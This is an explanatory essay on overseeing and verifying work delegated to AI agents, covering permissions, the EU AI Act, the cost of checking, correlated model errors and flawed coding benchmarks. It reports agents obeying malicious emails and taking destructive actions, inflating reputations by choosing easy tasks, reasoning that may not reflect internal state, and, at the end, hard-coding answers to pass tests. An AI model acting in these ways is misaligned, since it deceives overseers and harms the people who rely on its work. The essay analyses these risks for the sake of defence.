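If a request is unclear, the agent should ask. Suppose someone tells an assistant to cancel Thursday's meeting, but there are two that day, and the assistant is 70% sure which one the person means. If cancelling the wrong one costs €40 in time and apologies, a question that costs €2 avoids an average loss of €12 (30% of €40). More testing would not help, since even a flawless agent could not tell from the request which meeting the person meant.

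Agents may not query instructions often enough. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically. They argue that current AI systems have a wide zone, because a model will generally comply unless a request breaks one of its safety rules. A model's tendency to please may also make it reluctant to challenge a request. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass on a slight misunderstanding without noticing it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents learn to recognise requests that are permissible but ambiguous, and query them. They do not say how an agent should decide when to query, though Horvitz's calculation is one possible method.

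When the environment changes, asking questions at the start doesn't help, and an approval can go out of date. A manager who approves a €300 flight at nine o'clock has not approved paying €900 for it at noon. The agent then has to replan or escalate to a person, and Tomašev and colleagues would base this choice mainly on whether someone can undo the failed step. They also suggest agreeing on some responses in advance, such as naming a backup agent to take over if the original misses a deadline. They propose waiting periods or rising fees to discourage agents from replanning too readily, since a task may otherwise pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents.

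An unproven delegatee should start with a trial on small tasks. Tomašev and colleagues call this "graduated authority": a new agent works under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, and gains freedom as its record improves. The expected-loss rule roughly indicates how long the trial should last. With C = €5 and G + L = €100, the delegator can stop approving actions once the error rate is below 5%. Being 95% confident of that takes 59 actions without an error, which cost €295 to review. With G + L = €10,000, the threshold is 0.05%, and the trial takes about 6,000 actions, which cost about €30,000 to review. An agent that handles 20 such actions a week would need almost six years to complete the trial, and the delegator will have replaced the underlying model several times by then.

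The trial also has to resemble the real work. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A firm would learn little about how an agent translates contracts from a hundred well-translated lunch menus. A better trial would use old contracts for which the firm already has a good translation, because the work is equally hard but a mistake does no harm.

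### Limiting what can go wrong

When trials take too long and nobody knows the probabilities, the delegator can still reduce L. An agent that can spend at most €200 cannot lose €50 million, whatever its error rate. Unlike approval, such a limit also protects against errors nobody foresaw.

Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to permissions. For routine tasks with low stakes, an agent can hold standing permissions. For critical tasks, such as in healthcare or infrastructure, it should receive access only when needed and only until the task ends, in some cases after a person or third party approves. Permissions should also be specific. For example, an agent might be able to read certain rows of a database but not change them. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system should automatically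 revoke its access and that of any agents further down the chain.

These restrictions only work if the agent cannot get around them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a user's email, which needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. Telling the agent not to delete messages is a weak safeguard, because the model may make a mistake or follow instructions in a malicious email. The connection to the mailbox should therefore have no delete function. The paper cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents with access to email and a computer's command line carried out destructive actions and obeyed people other than their owners.

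Narrow permissions do not prevent every harm. An agent that is allowed to pay invoices can also pay fraudulent ones. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents, which found that current defences do not stop an agent from doing damage within its legitimate permissions. Some permitted actions will therefore still need approval.

For critical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues also propose higher trust thresholds and mandatory checks. An agent with an excellent overall reputation may still not meet the threshold for a particular task. The checks would be mandatory for whole classes of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data. Otherwise, they argue, agents that compete on price and speed will have an incentive to drop expensive checks.

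Oversight can make an AI agent more expensive than a person. If an agent charges €2 for a task but its work needs a €40 review, an experienced employee who does the task for €30 without a separate review is the better choice. Tomašev and colleagues expect that the cost of monitoring could outweigh an agent's lower fee for some high-consequence tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that safety could become a "luxury good". They suggest that markets for agents might offer a cheap service for routine tasks and a more expensive one with strong guarantees for critical tasks. People with less money might then have to rely on unverified work even when a failure would hurt them badly. The expected-loss rule can make this worse if the delegator measures losses only in money. With an error rate of 2%, the rule rejects a €5 check to avoid an €80 loss, but €80 may be a week's food for one customer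 and a minor annoyance for another. Tomašev and colleagues propose a minimum level of reliability for all users, but they do not estimate its cost or say who would pay. They present the problem as a risk, not as something they have observed.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act links oversight to risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for listed uses such as hiring and education, and safety components of certain regulated products. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Without the law, a delegator might ignore these risks because they fall mostly on other people.

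Springlex's text of *Article 14 Human oversight* requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is close to expected loss, but the Act gives no formula, and "combination" need not mean multiplication.

These requirements do not apply yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved a delay. According to the Council's *Timeline*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission says the delay will help ensure that technical standards are in place before the rules apply.

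Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues interpret it to mean that the right kind of oversight depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards, except in biometric identification, where human intervention is compulsory. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough for some of an agent's work, but a person must be able to intervene beforehand where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk.

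They would also set the level of oversight separately for each action. If an agent uses a credit-scoring model and an applicant's score falls close to the cut-off, the case needs closer oversight than one with a clear result. Chow's rule would select the same case because an error is most likely there. They suggest that the agent pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, so that other work can continue, and check those steps against current conditions before resuming them. However, they say that no existing system for controlling agents can determine oversight separately for each action.

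In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more sceptical that Article 14 suits agents. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand them, monitor them, override their output and stop them. In their view, this assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, which is difficult when it works at superhuman speed or alongside many other agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and a rollback only if there is a safe state to return to. Effective oversight may also be so expensive that it removes the main reason for using an agent.

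They identify a gap in the duties the Act assigns. The provider, which develops the system, must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to put the specified measures into practice. In the hiring example, the software company would have to make it possible for a recruiter to review rejections, but the employer might not have to arrange for anyone to do so.

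Many agents will fall outside Article 14, and it will be hard to tell whether some others do. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. An agent that analyses leases, for instance, is probably not high-risk in ordinary use, but might become so if a court relies on it to evaluate evidence.

Where the Act does apply, Fink warns in a legal analysis cited by Nannini and colleagues that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures that they could not realistically have prevented. In the expected-loss rule, such a person has an f close to zero, so the organisation pays C and prevents almost no errors. Whether regulators notice will depend on how they test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight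 works. A checklist can confirm that there is a reviewer and a stop button, but regulators need an experiment to find out how many errors the reviewer catches.

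## When is a result cheap enough to check?

The expected-loss rule takes the effort of checking a result as given, but that effort varies greatly between tasks. Some results that took months to produce take seconds to check, while others take almost as long to check as to produce. A delegator who understands why can choose a delegatee to suit the available checks, and can often make checking easier by asking for the work in a different form.

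### Why checking can cost less than doing

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. Dividing by each prime in turn finds the answer, 89 × 97, on the 24th attempt. Checking it takes one multiplication. The checker skips the 23 failed attempts, and the same is true of any task that consists mostly of searching. A mathematician may spend years on ideas that lead nowhere before finding a proof, but a reader only has to follow the steps that worked. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program can check the steps instead.

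Software checks can save further time because the same tests can be reused. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing automated tests that run in a minute. Over 30 versions of the program, each check takes nine minutes on average, including the time spent writing the tests, compared with perhaps an hour to read the code each time. If the program had only one version, reading the code would be faster.

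Checking takes much more work when the delegatee reports that it found nothing. If an agent reports that one of 200 contracts forbids resale, a lawyer can confirm this by reading one clause, but if it reports that none of them does, she has to read all 200, which is the job she delegated. Open-ended research involves many claims like this. A reader can easily check that each source in a literature review supports the sentence that cites it, but has to repeat the search to find out whether the review omits an important study. It may also take ten, twenty or even fifty years for people to fully appreciate a discovery, as Ouchi (1979) observed in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*.

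The lawyer could reduce her work by asking the agent to quote, from each contract, the clause that comes closest to restricting resale. She would read 200 clauses instead of 200 contracts, though she would miss any case where the agent quoted the wrong clause. She could also read 20 whole contracts chosen at random, which would give her a rough idea of how often the agent misses something but would not find any mistakes in the other 180. Sampling is enough for 10,000 product labels, where a few errors do little harm, but not if one missed clause could ruin a sale.

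### Output, procedure or selection

Ouchi, who studied organisations, argued that managers trying to control work can measure only what people do and what results from it. The right form of control therefore depends on whether managers can measure the results and whether they understand the process that produces them.

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Output easy to measure** | Control by output or procedure (the Apollo moon programme) | Control by output (a fashion boutique) |
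| **Output hard to measure** | Control by procedure (a tin-can plant) | Control by selection and shared values (a research laboratory) |

In the tin-can plant, engineers know that if every worker and machine follows the right steps, the plant is producing good cans, even if nobody looks at them. In the boutique, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin and markdowns on leftover stock. The Apollo programme could have used either method, since engineers could specify every step and see whether the capsule came back. Because even one failure would have been unacceptable, hundreds of ground controllers monitored the steps. A research laboratory can use neither method, so it hires people whose long training has given them a scientist's skills and values, and relies on customs such as seminars and publication to maintain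 both.

Ouchi also described a company's parts division, where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year while about 1,400 people worked in the warehouse. He attributed the difference to the method of control, since buyers could compare bids and test samples of what arrived, whereas warehouse foremen had to watch people work. The headcounts are weak evidence for this, because much of the warehouse staff picked and packed orders, and managers made up a similar share of both departments (14% in purchasing and 11% in the warehouse). But the buyers did avoid a lot of supervision by leaving it to the 3,000 manufacturers that supplied the parts.

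Ouchi illustrated his scheme but did not test it, though it is still a useful guide to choosing a delegatee. If the output is easy to measure, it matters little who does the work, because the check will reject the failures. Tomašev and colleagues call this "trustless" delegation. For example, a company with a good test for a software bug could send the bug to five unknown agents and keep the first repair that passes, as long as the agents work on a copy and can't damage anything.

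When the process is well understood but the outcome is not, the delegator needs a delegatee that follows the steps and leaves a record. Suppose a shop has to warn customers about a faulty kettle. It can't easily tell who has understood the warning, but it can check that an agent emailed every buyer and phoned those who didn't reply. Ordinary software may suit such work better than an AI agent, since it follows the same steps every time. If the shop does use an AI agent, a log of emails and calls is better evidence than the agent's own account. Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state.

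When the delegator can't check either the output or the process well, they have to rely on the delegatee's record and values. Ouchi's example is a hospital, where doctors' and nurses' qualifications certify their integrity as well as their technical skill. An AI agent is harder to rely on in this way. Ouchi warned that control through shared values cannot cope with high staff turnover, and a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, after which the agent's past record is that of a different model.

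Close monitoring also has a drawback with people that, on the usual view, it does not have with software. Ouchi argued that it offends people's sense of autonomy, so they comply without enthusiasm and then need even more supervision. Both considerations favour trusting a human expert with work that is hard to check, but monitoring an AI agent that does the same work.

### Splitting a task until someone can check it

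Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator keeps splitting any part of a task whose result is too subjective, costly or complex to check. The splitting continues until every part can be checked by an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test of a small piece of code. The contract with each delegatee then specifies the check.

Suppose a bicycle company wants a report on whether to start selling in Portugal, and an analyst would need two days to check all of it. She splits off three parts: collecting 40 sales figures with a link to the source of each, calculating growth rates, and listing 15 competitors' prices. She can check the figures in 40 minutes, the calculations in 5 and the prices in 15, an hour in total. Splitting the recommendation further would not give her a quick way to test whether it is right, so she can write it herself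 and delegate the other three parts.

Every part can pass its check even though the report as a whole is bad. For example, the report may leave out the largest competitor because no agent was assigned to decide which companies to include. The analyst therefore still needs to check how the parts fit together.

She also has to decide who does the checking. Tomašev and colleagues describe four methods, which a company could use as follows if it delegates its monthly payroll to an agent:

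- Direct inspection: the company's own accountant recalculates the payslips.
- Third-party audit: a company without an accountant pays an outside expert, a panel or a specialised auditing agent to check.
- Cryptographic proof: the agent supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program correctly on the given data. The proof can keep the salaries hidden from whoever checks it.
- Agreement among several agents: different agents calculate the payroll, the company accepts the majority's answer, and the agents that gave it share a reward.

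These methods can all miss errors. A cryptographic proof does not show that the program handles overtime properly or that the hours are right. A majority of agents may be wrong if they tend to make the same mistakes. Proofs and agreement among agents also add delay and computing costs, so a small company will often do better with an accountant and a spreadsheet.

If the payroll agent passes the tax calculations to another agent, Tomašev and colleagues would have the payroll agent check them and send the company signed records of the result. The company then checks those records and the payroll agent's own work. It doesn't have to check every agent in a long chain, but it has to rely on the quality of a check it did not see.

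For work that is hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues propose assuming that the delegatee has succeeded unless the delegator objects. The delegatee puts down a deposit before starting. To object, the delegator has to match the deposit within a set period, and if an automatic procedure cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. If each panel costs €200 and 3% of tasks go to one, the average cost is €6 per task. Because the delegator has to notice a fault before objecting, this arrangement helps when faults are easy to notice but hard to prove, as when a logo ignores half of the client's instructions. It does little about an error that stays hidden until the period has ended, though they would still lower the delegatee's reputation when the error came to light.

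### What if nobody can check the work precisely?

Tomašev and colleagues are inconsistent about work that is hard to verify. When they define verifiability, they say that tasks such as open-ended research require either highly trusted delegatees or expensive oversight, which implies that a delegator may hand them over. But they also call contract-first decomposition a "binding constraint" and make delegation depend on precise verification. Taken literally, this requirement rules out delegating open-ended research, even to an excellent researcher.

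A more moderate reading is that the delegator should split the task as far as is worthwhile and rely on trust for the rest. The dispute procedure supports this reading, since Tomašev and colleagues intend it especially for markets where work is highly subjective and hard to verify, and such markets would not exist if every delegated task had a precise check. The strict reading would also rule out valuable work that organisations have always delegated without being able to check it precisely, such as the work of the scientists in Ouchi's laboratory.

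The best argument for the strict rule is that a delegator learns how reliable an agent is by checking its earlier results, so an agent whose work nobody has checked has no record to rely on. A record of easily checked tasks, such as repairing software, is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check, as is a trial that does not resemble the real work. Tomašev and colleagues give no evidence about how far reliability carries over from one kind of work to the other. Until there is some, a delegator could follow the strict rule where a hidden failure would be serious and the moderate one where it could tolerate the loss. For example, a drug company might let a trusted agent suggest which compounds to study, but not set doses for patients.

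### Why workers check too little

Even when a check is worth the effort, the person responsible for it may skip it because they may get little of the benefit. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who uses AI on behalf of an institution, such as a hospital or a law firm. The worker can do a task themselves, delegate it to the AI, or delegate it and check the result. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task from scratch.

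In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure costs them 6 and 12. Doing the task costs the worker 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, and using the AI is free. Checking with effort s, from 0 to 1, costs the worker s and catches a share of the AI's errors equal to

φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs).

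Here α measures how good the worker is at checking. The institution bears only 30% of the worker's costs, for example through higher pay.

If β is 0.5, doing the task lowers the worker's utility by 2.5, to 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating without checking gives a utility of 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. The table also shows the results for a good checker, with α = 1, whose best choice of effort is 0.68.

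| What the worker does | Success rate | Worker's cost | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 75% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 0 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks, effort 0.68 | 80% | 1.19 | 4.03 | 8.48 |
| Delegates and checks, effort 1 | 82.5% | 1.58 | 3.97 | 8.98 |

The good checker's choice benefits both sides, but a poor checker will delegate without checking. When the worker catches an error, a second attempt succeeds 75% of the time, which is worth 0.75 × (8 + 6) = 10.5. The attempt costs 2.5, so catching the error is worth 8. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, and the first bit of checking effort catches errors at a rate of 2α per unit. The benefit per unit of that effort is therefore 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α and the cost is 1, so checking is worthwhile for the worker only if α is above 1/5.6, or about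 0.18.

The same caught error is worth 18.75 to the institution, which bears only 0.3 of each unit of effort. It would want a worker who delegates to do some checking whenever α is above about 0.02. The worker may skip the check without being lazy or overestimating the AI, because most of the benefit goes to someone else. In this model, the worker knows exactly how often the AI fails and correctly weighs the effort of checking against its benefits.

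Workers just above the 0.18 threshold do some checking, but too little to make up for the AI's lower success rate. With β at 0.5, the institution would be better off without AI until α reaches about 0.37. Even the good checker stops too early, since going from an effort of 0.68 to full effort would leave the worker only 0.07 worse off and the institution 0.49 better off.

Huang and colleagues therefore suggest paying workers for checking. With a payment of 0.2 per unit of effort, the threshold falls from 0.18 to 0.14 and the good checker's effort rises to 0.82. The institution's utility, net of the payment, rises from 8.48 to 8.57. But the institution must be able to observe the effort, and a record that someone had a document open for ten minutes does not show that they read it. Training people to check better also helps, and in most of the cases Huang and colleagues plot, it meets the institution's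 standard at a lower cost than training them to do the task more efficiently.

A more reliable AI can leave the institution worse off. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, an efficient worker who is poor at checking (β = 0.8, α = 0.1) gets a utility of 3.5 from doing the task and 3.1 from delegating it unchecked. The worker therefore does the task, and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, unchecked delegation gives the worker 3.8, so the worker switches to it. The institution's utility then falls to 6.2 because the AI still succeeds less often than the worker did.

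Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the model shows that rational workers can check too little, but not how often they do. They also applied it to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients, counting a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. Going by their percentages, the clinician got 17 diagnoses right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. According to the model, checking took 62% as long as making a diagnosis unaided but caught only 9% of the AI's errors, so this clinician should work without the AI.

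The 9% estimate is based on a difference of one patient. It also assumes that checking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, although the clinician may have corrected several of the AI's errors and introduced some new ones. Huang and colleagues use the calculation to illustrate how to apply the model to data and do not claim that it validates the model.

### Does automation get cheaper faster than checking?

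Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the shortage of checking to get worse as AI improves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) In a simplified version of their model, the two costs are

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t/S.

Here, i is the difficulty of automating the task, and K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. In the cost to verify, w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. For example, t might be milliseconds for an error in a program and years for an investment in a new company.

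A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a set budget. The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Suppose 60% of tasks are cheap enough to automate and 50% are cheap enough to check, but only 35% are both. Then for 25% of all tasks, firms have a reason to automate but can't afford to check the results.

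When computing power, K, doubles, the cost to automate halves and the cost to verify stays the same. With enough computing power, firms can automate every task, but people's time and experience still limit how much can be checked. This central claim is largely an assumption, because it follows directly from leaving K out of the cost to verify.

The assumption is doubtful for tasks with automatic checks. Proof checkers and software tests run on computers, so more computing power makes them cheaper too. If doubling K also halved t, both costs would fall at the same rate. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools and records of past failures can shorten t, but they treat these as investments that do not follow from growth in K. They also expect that using AI to check AI would create false confidence, because the two would make the same mistakes. However, their model produces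 this result because they assume a large penalty for shared errors.

Another difficulty is that the formula counts the entire wait, t, as part of the cost, even if the expert spends only an hour on the check, because Catalini and colleagues regard the expert as liable until the outcome is known. This makes sense for an investor whose company may fail in its eighth year. But it can overstate the cost when someone can judge the work by its procedure long before the outcome, as in Ouchi's tin-can plant.

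Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will make people worse at checking. Junior staff gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, there will be fewer experts later. In the simplified model, experience settles at

S = (time spent on routine work + time spent on simulated practice)/d,

where d is the rate at which experience fades. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on simulated practice, and d is 0.1. S is then 5. If automation reduces routine work to 10% of their time, S falls to 2 and checking becomes two and a half times as expensive. Raising simulated practice to 40% would prevent this.

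In this version of the model, people gain no experience from checking, which seems wrong. Editors and code reviewers presumably learn a good deal from other people's mistakes. If people in the example spent the freed 30% of their time on checking, and learned half as much from it as from routine work, S would fall only to 3.5 and the effort of checking would rise by 43% instead of 150%.

The evidence that Catalini and colleagues cite supports parts of this account. They point to research showing that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, which fits their argument about lost training but does not show that expertise has declined. They also note that the first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This suggests that the cost of checking affects which tasks people delegate, but showing that the gap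 between the two costs is widening would require measuring both over time. A widening gap is more plausible for work with slow feedback, such as corporate strategy, than for work that a program can check.

Delegators can sometimes shorten the wait by asking the agent for a prediction they can check sooner. Suppose a company uses an agent to recommend job applicants and wants to know whether those it hires will still be doing well in five years. It could ask the agent to predict which of them will pass their six-month probation, and compare the predictions with the results. But an agent that predicts probation results well may still be a poor judge of who will succeed in the long run.

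## When can the check itself be trusted?

An easy check is of little use if it often passes bad work. This can happen because the worker and the checker miss the same errors, because the check measures something other than what the delegator wants, or because the worker finds a way to pass without doing the task.

How much a pass proves also depends on how often the delegatee succeeds. Suppose a test passes every correct repair to a program and 5% of the faulty ones. If an agent gets 60% of its repairs right, only about 3% of the repairs that pass are faulty. But if the bug is so hard that only 2% of attempts succeed, 71% of the repairs that pass are faulty. A company that sends this bug to many unknown agents will soon get a repair that passes, but if it keeps the first one, that repair will probably be faulty.

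### Shared blind spots

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that AI models write, defend and test for weaknesses. The paper's model of how flaws escape builds on work from the 1980s by Eckhardt and Lee, who studied programs written by separate teams, and it fits any worker and checker. For a case x, let b(x) be the probability that the worker introduces a flaw and t(x) the probability that the checker would miss it. Averaged over all cases, the share in which a flaw escapes is

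E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The first term is the worker's flaw rate times the checker's miss rate. The second is their covariance, which is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws in the same cases where the worker tends to make them.

Suppose an agent writes small programs with a flaw rate of 10%, and a second agent that reviews them has a miss rate of 20%, averaged over all the programs. If the covariance between the two agents' errors is zero, 2% of the programs contain a flaw that escapes review. Now suppose one program in five must handle dates in several time zones, which both agents find hard. The first agent gets half of these wrong, and the reviewer would miss 60% of the flaws in them. The first agent gets all the other programs right, and the reviewer would miss only 10% of any flaws in those. The overall rates are still 10% and 20%, but 6% of the programs (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6) now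 contain a flaw that escapes review.

Ghanem measures this effect with a ratio:

ρ = actual escape rate / (flaw rate × miss rate).

Here ρ is 6% / 2% = 3. When ρ is 1, the two agents' failures are independent. ρ can be below 1 if the checker is especially good at finding the kinds of flaw the worker makes.

In the expected-loss rule, a ρ of 3 cuts the share of errors that the reviewer catches, f, from 80% to 40%. If each review costs €5 and correcting an error is worth €100, reviewing a program saves €8 on average when f is 80% but only €4 when it is 40%, which is less than the review costs. Adding a second reviewer with the same weakness lowers the escape rate proportionally less than it would if failures were independent: from 6% to 3.6% in the time-zone example, rather than from 2% to 0.4%.

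To estimate ρ, a delegator needs some of the worker's own flaws and some flaws from elsewhere. If the reviewer misses 30 of 50 flaws made by the worker and 20 of 100 planted by somebody else, ρ is 60% / 20% = 3. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. The planted flaws need to be realistic, because if they are easier to spot than real ones, ρ will look high even when the two models share no particular weakness. The delegator can still use the 60% miss rate on the worker's own flaws to judge how much to rely on this reviewer.

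Ghanem's central hypothesis is that ρ will exceed 1 when the models that build, defend and test software share training data, a model family or a vendor. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this across all three roles, and the paper reports no experiment of its own.

### How similar are AI models' mistakes?

Researchers have mostly compared models that do the same task, which shows how far their mistakes overlap but does not measure ρ between a worker and a checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a large overlap. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate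 models, even those from different companies.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common. But whatever their cause, shared errors are a problem for a delegator who relies on a majority vote.

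Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If their errors are about equally large, averaging the three forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. At 0.2, three people's forecasts would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

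Programs are a better test for delegation, because engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions that vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, although they used different models and programming languages.

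Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of the failures. The other 47 failed on an average of about 173 inputs, so much of the benefit came from outvoting the worst one. The experiment also used only one specification.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed where its programs failed. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest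 input a problem allows, and programmers are also likely to forget to test these cases.

The closest evidence on checking comes from studies in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after the study controlled for accuracy.

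Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The models they studied are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. Fewer flaws can escape even when ρ rises. If better models cut the flaw rate from 10% to 4% and the miss rate from 20% to 10%, the escape rate falls from 6% to 2% even if ρ rises from 3 to 5. But a delegator who assumed independence would expect an escape rate of 0.4% with the better models.

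### When the test measures the wrong thing

A checker can test for the wrong thing even if it shares no blind spots with the worker. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading measure of coding ability, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as solving the problem if it passes automatic tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2026. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected patches that worked. The figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, but the flawed problems it found make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* adds that models which have seen a problem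 in training are more likely to pass, because they know details that the tests require and the description leaves out. An increase in score may therefore come from remembering the problems rather than from programming better.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some of the benchmark's tests require the exact name the original programmer gave to part of the code, which nobody could work out from the task description. A delegator who uses such a test may reject a good agent or pay for repeated attempts at a task that no agent can pass.

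Tests can also accept work that the delegator cannot use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore counts a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a 34% approval rate scores 50%. On this scale, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

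The maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code, which may not matter to someone who needs a script for one afternoon. But they rejected others because the patches broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. For these reasons, METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do.

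METR found few patches that the tests had wrongly rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of the problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect more bad tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study, estimates how much work remains after code passes its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found that a project could accept none of them unchanged. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average, mostly because they lacked adequate tests, documentation or formatting. These patches could still save time, since the original programmers had needed about 78 minutes per task, but a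 delegator who saw only the test results would have expected to save all 78 minutes.

The gap between passing tests and doing the task can be wider in research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. An automatic test could have confirmed that the code ran, but not that the experiments answered the question. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but authors also know better than most reviewers what would count as an answer.

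### When the delegatee games the check

A delegatee may find a way to pass the check that is easier than doing the task. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent for a program that calculates delivery charges, and gives it 12 sample parcels with the correct charge for each. The agent could write a program that recognises those 12 parcels and returns the expected charges. The program would pass every test but couldn't calculate the charge for any other parcel.

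Training may encourage this behaviour. Developers often reward models for passing automatic tests, and METR warns in a 2025 study that pursuing higher scores on such tests could make cheating more common.

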